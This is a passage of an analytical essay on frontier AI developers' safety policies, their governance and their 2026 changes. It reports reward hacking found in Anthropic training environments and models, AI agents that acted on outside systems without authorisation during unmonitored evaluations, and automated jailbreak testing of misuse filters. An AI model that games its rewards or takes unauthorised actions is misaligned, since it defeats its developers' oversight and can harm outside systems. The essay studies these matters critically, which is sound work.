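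The policy deserves less credit for the security controls. Anthropic had described the two-person rule in July 2023, two months before it published the RSP. It also had a commercial reason to guard the weights, which are among its most valuable property. The policy probably affected the timing and order of the work, since Anthropic reported that its security targets helped the team decide what to do first and persuade others to go along.

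The deadline also affected how Anthropic defined success. The misuse half of ASL-3 requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In the report that found the standard met, Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It described stricter readings but rejected them because it judged that the benefit did not justify the burden. It also expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. Some readers will find that alarming, but Wiblin had wanted companies to publish such figures so that outsiders could dispute them.

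The change to the security half is more troubling because its timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old wording and lowered it. The timing could also be innocent. Before a launch under ASL-3, staff have to write a report showing that the company meets each requirement, and they are most likely to notice then that a phrase is stricter than intended. Anthropic may also have met the old wording with temporary measures, which the policy allowed, and found them too expensive to keep.

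Knowing when the evaluators first failed to clear Opus 4, and what the security team's own assessments had found by then, would help to decide between these explanations. If the evaluators first failed to clear the model before 14 May, the older and broader standard applied for a time, and Anthropic either met it, used temporary measures or broke its policy.

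## Uneven uptake by other developers and the first legal duties, 2024 to 2026

While Anthropic was building its filters and access controls, most other large developers were still writing their first scaling policies, as they had promised governments they would. From 2025, legislators in Europe and California began to turn parts of that promise into law. Most of these developers' policies contain much less about who makes decisions and what staff should do than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

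### From a summit promise to twelve policies

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul a few days later, and four more signed afterwards. Each promised a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

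By December 2025, nine of the other seventeen signatories had published a frontier safety policy, bringing METR's count to twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a policy.

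A published policy did not always mean new work for engineers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark, so until then its engineers mainly had to track that score. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrated on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It left out the risk of models copying themselves because it thought the research was too immature.

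### Who decides and who can object

Five of the largest developers differ widely in what they write down about decisions and complaints. The table uses the policies METR quoted in December 2025, except for Google DeepMind's entry, which comes from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Who decides | How staff can report a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No named person or body; legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation | No channel described |
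| Meta | A "leadership team" that can approve a release or ask for more tests or safeguards | No channel described |
| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" handle risks; no release procedure described | To government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety |
| Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Existing company channels, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation |
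| Amazon | Senior leaders, who review the safeguards before a launch | No channel described |

Microsoft's version is the most complete. Its executive officers must also judge whether the people recommending a release made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do, which is a sensible check on weak testing. At Amazon, evaluators who find that a model has crossed a threshold report to the chief security officer, the lawyers and the senior vice-president whose team built the model. The senior vice-president can stop the launch but also has the most to lose from stopping it.

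Google DeepMind has become less specific about who takes part in these decisions. In February 2025 it named three internal councils, but the September version of its framework replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". In April 2026 it added a one-paragraph section on governance that still names nobody. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section thin. An engineer who thought colleagues had skipped an evaluation could not find out from the public framework whom to tell.

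Meta replaced its policy in the same month with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework also covers loss of control, meaning models that act on their own in ways people cannot stop. Meta promised that each major model, starting with Muse Spark, would come with a report on its test results, the reasons for its release and the gaps in testing. Meta said that it had strengthened how it makes deployment decisions, but did not say in the announcement who makes them.

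None of the five describes training its staff in the policy. Microsoft's omission is odd because it had earlier insisted on security training, but it may well train its AI engineers too and see no need to say so publicly. The chip maker NVIDIA, by contrast, described ongoing staff training, regular safety drills, and interviews in which engineers report early signs of risk that formal tests might miss.

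In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct a typical AI developer's controls. They found nobody named as responsible for pausing a system, assessing catastrophic risk or reporting incidents, but noted that companies may have such people without naming them publicly.

### Grading the twelve documents

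Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve policies against 65 criteria for good risk management. They drew the criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, which is based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a developer received between 0%, for no mention, and 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, a second scored governance, and two more checked every score for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average in which those four areas count equally.

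| Developer | Overall | Risk governance | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 25% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or below |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or below |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or below |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 10% or below |

Magic, the South Korean company Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 11% overall. The median was 18%.

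The low totals partly reflect demanding criteria, which describe what mature industries do after decades of accidents and which the study calls aspirational. SaferAI also measured the companies against a framework that its own staff had helped to write, and it had advised G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. It disclosed the advice and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 generously.

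Ten of the twelve developers scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether a model may go ahead. But only Anthropic scored above 25% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven developers scored zero on internal audit.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, the everyday habits that make staff notice danger. NVIDIA scored highest at 75%, mostly for the practices described above. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory security training, and xAI got the same score partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

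On provisions for employees to raise concerns, Anthropic scored 90% for its anonymous channel, its protection against retaliation and its promise not to silence former employees. G42 also scored 90%. OpenAI scored 25% because its policy lets any employee raise a concern but does not promise protection from retaliation. The study counts eight developers at 10% or below, but with OpenAI at 25% there can be only seven.

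These figures grade companies' documents and don't directly measure their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will score below a careless one with a well-written policy. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model also exceeded the limits on hacking test scores in xAI's draft policy. xAI published its final policy in August without those limits.

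The scores are also becoming outdated. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

### Does good practice spread?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top". He says good practice spreads in three ways. Talented people prefer to work for a responsible company, so its rivals must improve or lose them. Customers choose products they can trust. Once one company has shown that a safeguard is affordable, others find it harder to call it impractical. If this is right, a company can make its competitors safer without any law, which also gives it a reason to stay at the front of the field.

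Imitation is the best-supported explanation for why other developers adopted these policies. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind lists both companies' policies among the work that informed its own. Meta's new vocabulary of "scaling" and "preparedness" also resembles its rivals'. However, most of the later policies followed a summit promise to governments that had a deadline, and xAI published its draft in the month of that deadline. Later developers probably took the form of their policies from earlier ones and published them because of the promise. Six signatories published nothing, which suggests that neither influence was enough by itself.

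Two years after the first policy, the easiest improvements also seem not to have spread far among developers. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer copying the best clause on every criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best clauses together would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies need no new science to appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team, since banks have had both for decades. The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the gap used to be wider.

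Clauses that take competitors into account did spread. Anthropic and OpenAI already had exceptions for when rivals were careless, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added a clause letting it judge a model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. Nobody has shown that one company copied another, and each may have reached the idea through the same worry about competition. Either way, a lapse at one company can now weaken the standards at the others. Stelling and colleagues also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

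The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's policy raised the recommended security for dangerous models to include protection against insiders, eleven months after Anthropic had narrowed its own insider protections. But the policy also allows Google DeepMind to accept lower security for such a model if it matches what other developers apply to similar ones.

The evidence that competition for staff drives these policies is weaker. Jan Leike and John Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in 2024, so a reputation for safety can attract senior people. But if fear of losing staff were driving policy, companies would compete hardest over staff protections. Most of the twelve documents include no protection for people who speak up.

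Customers may even draw companies' attention away from catastrophic risks. Cohere's framework is the one most obviously aimed at buyers, and in it Cohere invites them to run their own tests before launch. SaferAI gave it the lowest score, partly because SaferAI was looking for something other than what buyers want. A bank that buys a model cares whether it leaks data or writes insecure code, and has little reason to pay for protection against a pandemic.

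Anthropic gave its own verdict on the theory in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

### What the law requires inside the company

Developers are free to ignore scores and promises made at summits, but the European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

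The Code is unusually specific about who does what. A signatory must assign four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company handles risk
- owning the risks, which includes managing them and responding to serious incidents
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving assurance, from inside and where appropriate outside the company, that the work is adequate.

A company must divide responsibilities for risk among its board, executives and operational teams, along with internal and external auditors "if available". Separating the people responsible for a risk from those who check it is standard in banking, but most of the twelve policies don't do this. Because of the words "if available", a company with no internal auditors does not seem obliged to hire any.

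Signatories must also "promote a healthy risk culture", so that the people who hold these responsibilities take a balanced view of risk. A regulator will find it much harder to check whether these people feel able to delay a launch than whether a company has filled their posts.

The Code affects engineers most directly through testing. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points during a model's life and a full assessment before they put it on the market. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might turn this into rules. Engineers would run the lighter tests each time effective compute doubled, after each stage of later training, and before giving a new team access to the model or giving the model new tools. If a training run reached eight times the compute of the last tested model, the doubling rule would require three rounds of tests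 during training, while Anthropic's fourfold rule would require one. METR chose the doubling interval, and a company could satisfy the Code with a different one if it could justify the choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. The law sets no standard for how strict any of these must be. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

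This gives companies a reason to commit to less in writing. A firm promise with a number in it earns a better score from SaferAI, but a prosecutor could also show that the company had broken it, so the company's lawyers will prefer vague wording such as "as appropriate".

However their frameworks are worded, SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This creates work between launches as well as before them.

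The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the public, or a breach of the law itself, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be covered. A developer cannot use a contract to prevent protected reports or punish employees for making them, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel. The former OpenAI employees who published an open letter in 2024 had asked for much of this, but they had also wanted to be free to raise their concerns in public, which these provisions do not cover.

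Other states are following. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors could compare a policy with what engineers actually do, which is impossible from documents alone. But they can do this only if they are allowed to check more than whether staff filed the right reports.

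### Two frameworks at Anthropic

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its RSP in place. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the RSP of that time rather than the framework because the RSP was more comprehensive.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the RSP separate from the legal document. If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any commitment in its RSP, it would probably cut the ones it was least sure of meeting, which are often the most ambitious. A separate legal text lets the company keep experimenting in the RSP. The drawback is that the stronger promises stay voluntary, so the company can withdraw them without breaking the law.

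Google DeepMind kept a single document, and its new governance section looks like a response to regulation. The Code calls for companies to define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation", and Google DeepMind now writes that it has defined and allocated them "across all levels of the organization". The company does not give the Code as its reason, but the wording is hard to explain otherwise. That wording does not specify who holds any of the responsibilities.

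So far, there is more evidence that the law has changed what companies publish than that it has changed what they do. The rules on internal use and whistleblowers are the most likely to affect daily work, because a company cannot meet them by rewording a policy. Even with these rules, having two frameworks complicates reporting for staff. An Anthropic employee who sees colleagues break a rule that appears only in the RSP can use the company's anonymous channel, but may have no breach of the law to report to the attorney general.

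## Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026

Anthropic could withdraw the promises in its RSP without breaking any law, and on 24 February 2026 it withdrew the best-known one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this commitment with a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

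### The old and new rules

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Training or release stops until the required safeguards, or equally good temporary ones, are ready | Anthropic promises to delay only in two competitive situations |
| Models that could help a novice make weapons | ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic keeps or improves its ASL-3 protections, for chemical and biological weapons |
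| More dangerous models | Higher safety levels, mostly still without defined safeguards | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to all developers |
| AI research | One threshold for doing a junior researcher's work, another for dramatically faster progress | One threshold for models well placed to sabotage their developer, another for automating or greatly speeding up large teams' research |
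| Timing of assessments | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of significantly more capable models |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if it admits the risk and presses for regulation | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to go ahead |
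| Outside review | Yearly, of procedure only | The same, plus a review of the substance in some cases |

The new promise to delay covers only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research, and it applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their safeguards before going ahead. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, although close races were the most dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races.

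Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to pause unless it could show that a rival was seriously endangering the world. The new version lets it continue unless it has good evidence about its rivals' progress or safeguards, which rivals have little reason to supply. After readers asked about this, Anthropic added in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the choice to its executives.

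The steps Anthropic promises to take alone are mostly ones it was already taking. For models that could help expert teams create new weapons, it will extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and warn governments about the most worrying routes to harm. It recommends that the industry secure the same models to roughly the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. For models that automate research, it recommends controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its own security standard so that it no longer covered employees with access to the weights. It must now describe such gaps between its practice and its advice in its risk reports.

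### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic had found its thresholds hard to measure. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act together, but it had only a weak case to show them.

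The higher safety levels also looked too hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged it "currently not possible" to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers and expected any solution to need help from national security agencies. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

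Competition was the third reason. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reported. Semafor quoted an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

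Anthropic also judged the results of the race to the top to be mixed. It credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union. But neither its rivals nor governments had agreed to act when a model reached a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and had pushed for it for about a year. He wanted such policies to make companies work hard on safeguards and to give lawmakers practices to copy. He thought they could do both without an unbreakable promise, as long as companies found it embarrassing to miss their own standards. He had never counted on the policies to produce a long voluntary pause.

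He also thought the old policy had begun to misdirect staff. During preparations for ASL-3, getting the misuse filters running required help from busy people in several departments, and the policy had made clear to all of them that the company wanted it done. Preparing for ASL-4 had no such urgency. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to withstand state hackers by then without a pause that might last years. Staff could try projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement came late. He worried, too, that attention to model weights had drawn effort away from many small security fixes.

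Karnofsky was defending his own decision, but he had seen the work from inside, and his account shows a limit of gates. Engineers will hurry to meet a gate's requirement only if they think they can. If it looks impossible, a manager has more reason to hope the rule changes than to start work on meeting it.

The argument about measurement is less convincing. The old policy already treated an inconclusive test like a positive one, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. Uncertainty makes it harder to persuade other companies without making a model safer. The argument about a lone pause is stronger, though any developer can use it, because each can point to a rival it considers less careful. It also rests on a forecast, since Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

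### What the promise had been worth

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer, for instance, might have joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe. In 2024 Nick Joseph had said that his team would refuse to train a model in breach of the RSP, but that did not protect against a rewrite of the RSP that allowed the same training run.

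Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He admitted that people could easily have read the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Critics who had discussed the policy with Anthropic's staff over the years remembered hearing that it would change as the company learned more, but not that it depended on competitors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a summary by the AI governance research group GovAI, also describes the original policy as a commitment to pause. The critics' reading is better, because an exception for emergencies is much narrower than a condition that rivals make the same promise, and Anthropic could have included that condition from the start.

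The two sides also disagree about what a policy is for. Karnofsky wanted people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption that changing a promise is wrong. He thought rigid commitments about a fast-moving technology often turn out to be mistakes, and that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. But outsiders can't see most of the evidence they would need to judge a change on its merits, while they can often check whether a company followed a fixed rule.

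Mowshowitz thought the new version depended on trusting Anthropic, because the company decides what counts as a strong argument for safety, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He also complained that the policy had no gate before release. This is slightly overstated, since the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve relevant training and release decisions. But for most models the officer no longer has a fixed condition to apply, so a refusal would rest on personal judgement, which colleagues trying to meet a launch date could dispute.

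Mowshowitz also feared that Anthropic would lose the practical ability to pause. The old policy required the company to warn its teams that a training run might stop. If nobody expects a halt, managers will commit all their chips and schedule time, and stopping will be harder. He expected the policy and its new reports to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but he would not count any of it as a commitment.

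### Public deadlines in place of a gate

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "forcing function", meaning something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Many of the goals need people from different departments who answer to different managers, and all of them can see from the published goals and dates what the company wants and when. Every full-time employee can read the complete version of the roadmap. For several goals, Anthropic also stated how confident it was of succeeding.

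A deadline of this kind puts less pressure on the rest of the company than a gate does, because missing it doesn't delay a launch. Anthropic only has to admit on its website that it is late. OpenAI's promise of chips to its Superalignment team had the same weakness, but Anthropic's goals are more specific, so a shortfall is easier to see.

By late 2026 the roadmap had been running long enough to check:

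| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a trial of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
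| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Checks that Claude follows its constitution, the document describing how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly complete; retired on 19 October |
| Automated attacks on Anthropic's own misuse filters | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of misuse, and central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
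| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; extended in October |

The best result was the system for attacking the company's own filters, which passed a test Anthropic had set in advance. The system had to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic tried it on eight questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, whereas the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The goal had also mentioned chemical weapons, which this comparison did not cover, and Anthropic had yet to publish a full account.

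Anthropic came closest to missing its goal on Claude's constitution. *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to thoroughly test the company's evidence that Claude behaves well, partly by checking whether its methods could detect models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It also tried a check of its training data and sensibly stopped running it routinely after it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. But Anthropic retired the whole goal 18 days after its target date without announcing a replacement, and the label "retired" makes it easy to overlook that the testing was unfinished.

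Under the retired goal, Anthropic also planned to assess the behaviour of any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public, which was close to a condition for release. The Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a model to be used inside the company before the assessment was complete, and expected usually to do so. Anthropic still reports these assessments, but its roadmap no longer includes a goal to carry them out before release.

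Anthropic had loosened another part of the same goal in July, in a change it called a clarification. At first, the company planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. If it changed the text on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline would move from the start of April to the end of August.

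Anthropic moved the security trial for a better reason. Ten days before the deadline, it shifted people to the broad programme of security improvements, where it expected larger benefits. This fits Karnofsky's worry that the company had neglected small fixes. By the end of the trial, staff had built working prototypes and tested how these affected productivity, but had done little of the physical security work in the original plan.

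Anthropic justified the roadmap as a way to coordinate many departments, but the goals completed so far mostly don't test whether it does this, because a small group can write a report or build a prototype with limited help. The security programme is a much better test because it requires changes throughout the company, but it isn't due until July 2027.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

Roadmap goals set out what staff should build, and risk reports are supposed to show whether the result is good enough. Anthropic published the first risk report in February 2026. The company already assessed each model's dangerous abilities at launch. A risk report also covers how those abilities could lead to disaster and how well the safeguards would prevent it, and it must explain why the benefits justify any remaining risk.

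Experts inside the company write the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust with the colleagues' criticism, so an objection reaches the directors even if the executives reject it. However, the reports don't coincide with launches, and Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic was releasing models about every two months, so a model can be in use well before a full report covers it. A significantly stronger model comes with a shorter analysis, but this only partly makes up for the delay.

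The largest improvement on the old policy is that outsiders may judge whether a report's conclusions are right. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. After the executives approve a report, the reviewers receive it up to a week later than the directors do and have 30 days to comment.

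Anthropic has changed these rules several times since February. In April it allowed the trust to request a review and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees, because the company was growing and some of the material was very sensitive. Everyone else with ordinary clearance receives a version with minimal cuts. These reasons are understandable, but Anthropic relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version is misleading, and it now guarantees the full report to fewer employees.

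### Sixteen employees

Anthropic's staff found it hardest to test whether a model could do an AI researcher's job. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR reviewed Anthropic's finding on automated research and found that it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

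Asking staff is a reasonable way to begin, because people who have used a model for weeks know things about it that a test won't show. Models can score well on short, tidy tasks and still fail at a researcher's job, which includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong.

Sixteen is a small number, though. If a company picked 16 of its researchers at random and all of them answered no, about one in six of all its researchers could still think the answer was yes, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A larger survey would fix that problem but not the more serious one, which is that the respondents share an employer. They may own shares in it, and they know that a yes could mean more work and a delay. They may also be reluctant to believe that a model could replace them. People are also not good judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced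 programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

The answers also shouldn't be judged by headcount, because the threshold concerns what a model can do. One researcher who has got a model to do a colleague's job is stronger evidence than 15 who haven't managed it. As Joseph points out, no negative result is final. A company could therefore investigate every yes. It could also choose the respondents at random, keep their answers anonymous, publish the exact question, and compare the answers with records of the work that models complete.

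The February policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9).

The April wording compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut a year's improvement to threefold, but help from AI kept it at ninefold. Threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold, so AI would have doubled the pace, and the model might have crossed the threshold. In July Anthropic added that the pace must also be double the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, so steady ninefold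 growth no longer counts.

Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that if progress is steady overall, it may well stay that way. That is a fair reason for the change, but the change also raised the threshold as the models were approaching it.

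## Work stopped and engineers reassigned, April to September 2026

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to other work and halted most new features less than two months after giving up its general promise to pause. That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation, and each company stopped some of its training. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own posts, chiefly Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Journalists added details from briefings and interviews but also relied on the companies for what had stopped and when.

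### Product engineers move to security

By early April, Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Mythos, its newest model, was capable enough for well-funded attackers to want it. Staff used so many AI agents that older methods of controlling and monitoring access were no longer suitable, and engineers kept adding computing systems that needed protection. The team therefore directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the defences, and this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

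The 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Anthropic does not say who ordered the moves. A security team can't normally take 150 engineers from product managers, so senior executives must at least have agreed.

Anthropic described all this on 31 August, in the same post as its response to the unauthorised actions it had disclosed on 30 July. The reassignment began almost four months before that disclosure, and before the July investigation that uncovered the incidents, so it did not start as part of that response. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) links the timing to Mythos. At about the time the reassignment began, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos publicly because of the security risks.

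Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Under such a rule, a team goes back when it finishes, whenever that is, so a product manager who wants her engineers back has a reason to help them. Nick Joseph makes the same argument for gates on models. The manager also has a reason to press for a lenient reading of the criteria. Anthropic did not publish the criteria with its account or say who judged whether a team had met them.

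The engineers reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from the computing clusters by default, and retired old systems. Much of this was the unglamorous security work that Holden Karnofsky feared the old RSP had crowded out.

Anthropic gives no total cost. If 150 engineers spent two to three months on the work, it took 25 to 38 work years, compared with at least 1,400 for Microsoft's halt to Windows development in 2002. The estimate leaves out the researchers' time and whatever the company lost by delaying new features.

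### A month's freeze on training environments

In April, Anthropic also halted work on its reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks it trains models on. If the scoring has a loophole, a model can earn a high score without doing the task, and training then reinforces this cheating, known as reward hacking. In February, staff had seen signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, so they discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

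By spring, engineers were building environments faster than the company could check them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to judge each one it flagged, and unresolved faults were accumulating. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is doing.

For about a month, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for its production models. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying system, while the engineers who owned the environments tested and repaired them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. A repaired environment needed a new certificate before Anthropic could use it in another training run.

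The freeze stopped work by the people who build and change environments. Anthropic does not say that it stopped training, so it may have lost a month of new tasks rather than a month of progress on the models. The 10% figure is striking because those environments were already in use and had been subject to automatic review. But some of the faults may have been harmless, since an impossible task wastes computing power but does not always teach a model to cheat.

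Anthropic later tested the effect of such faults by training a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model was much more likely than the company's released models to take harmful actions for a high score. The result supports treating the quality of training tasks as a safety matter. But the experiment can't show how much harm the faults did in normal training, because a model trained only on faulty tasks encounters them far more often than one trained on a mixture in which one task in ten is faulty.

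Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the new checks as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It could also have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissed warnings, much as Microsoft's security reviewers reopened bugs that product teams had relabelled as harmless.

### What Anthropic paused in the summer

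The spring effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The incidents it disclosed in July happened during evaluations it had not monitored live.

In response, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted its own after adding a monitor that can block an action, end the test and alert a person. Outside tests resumed under practices that Anthropic asked each organisation to commit to, including continuous monitoring and a written statement of what the model may do.

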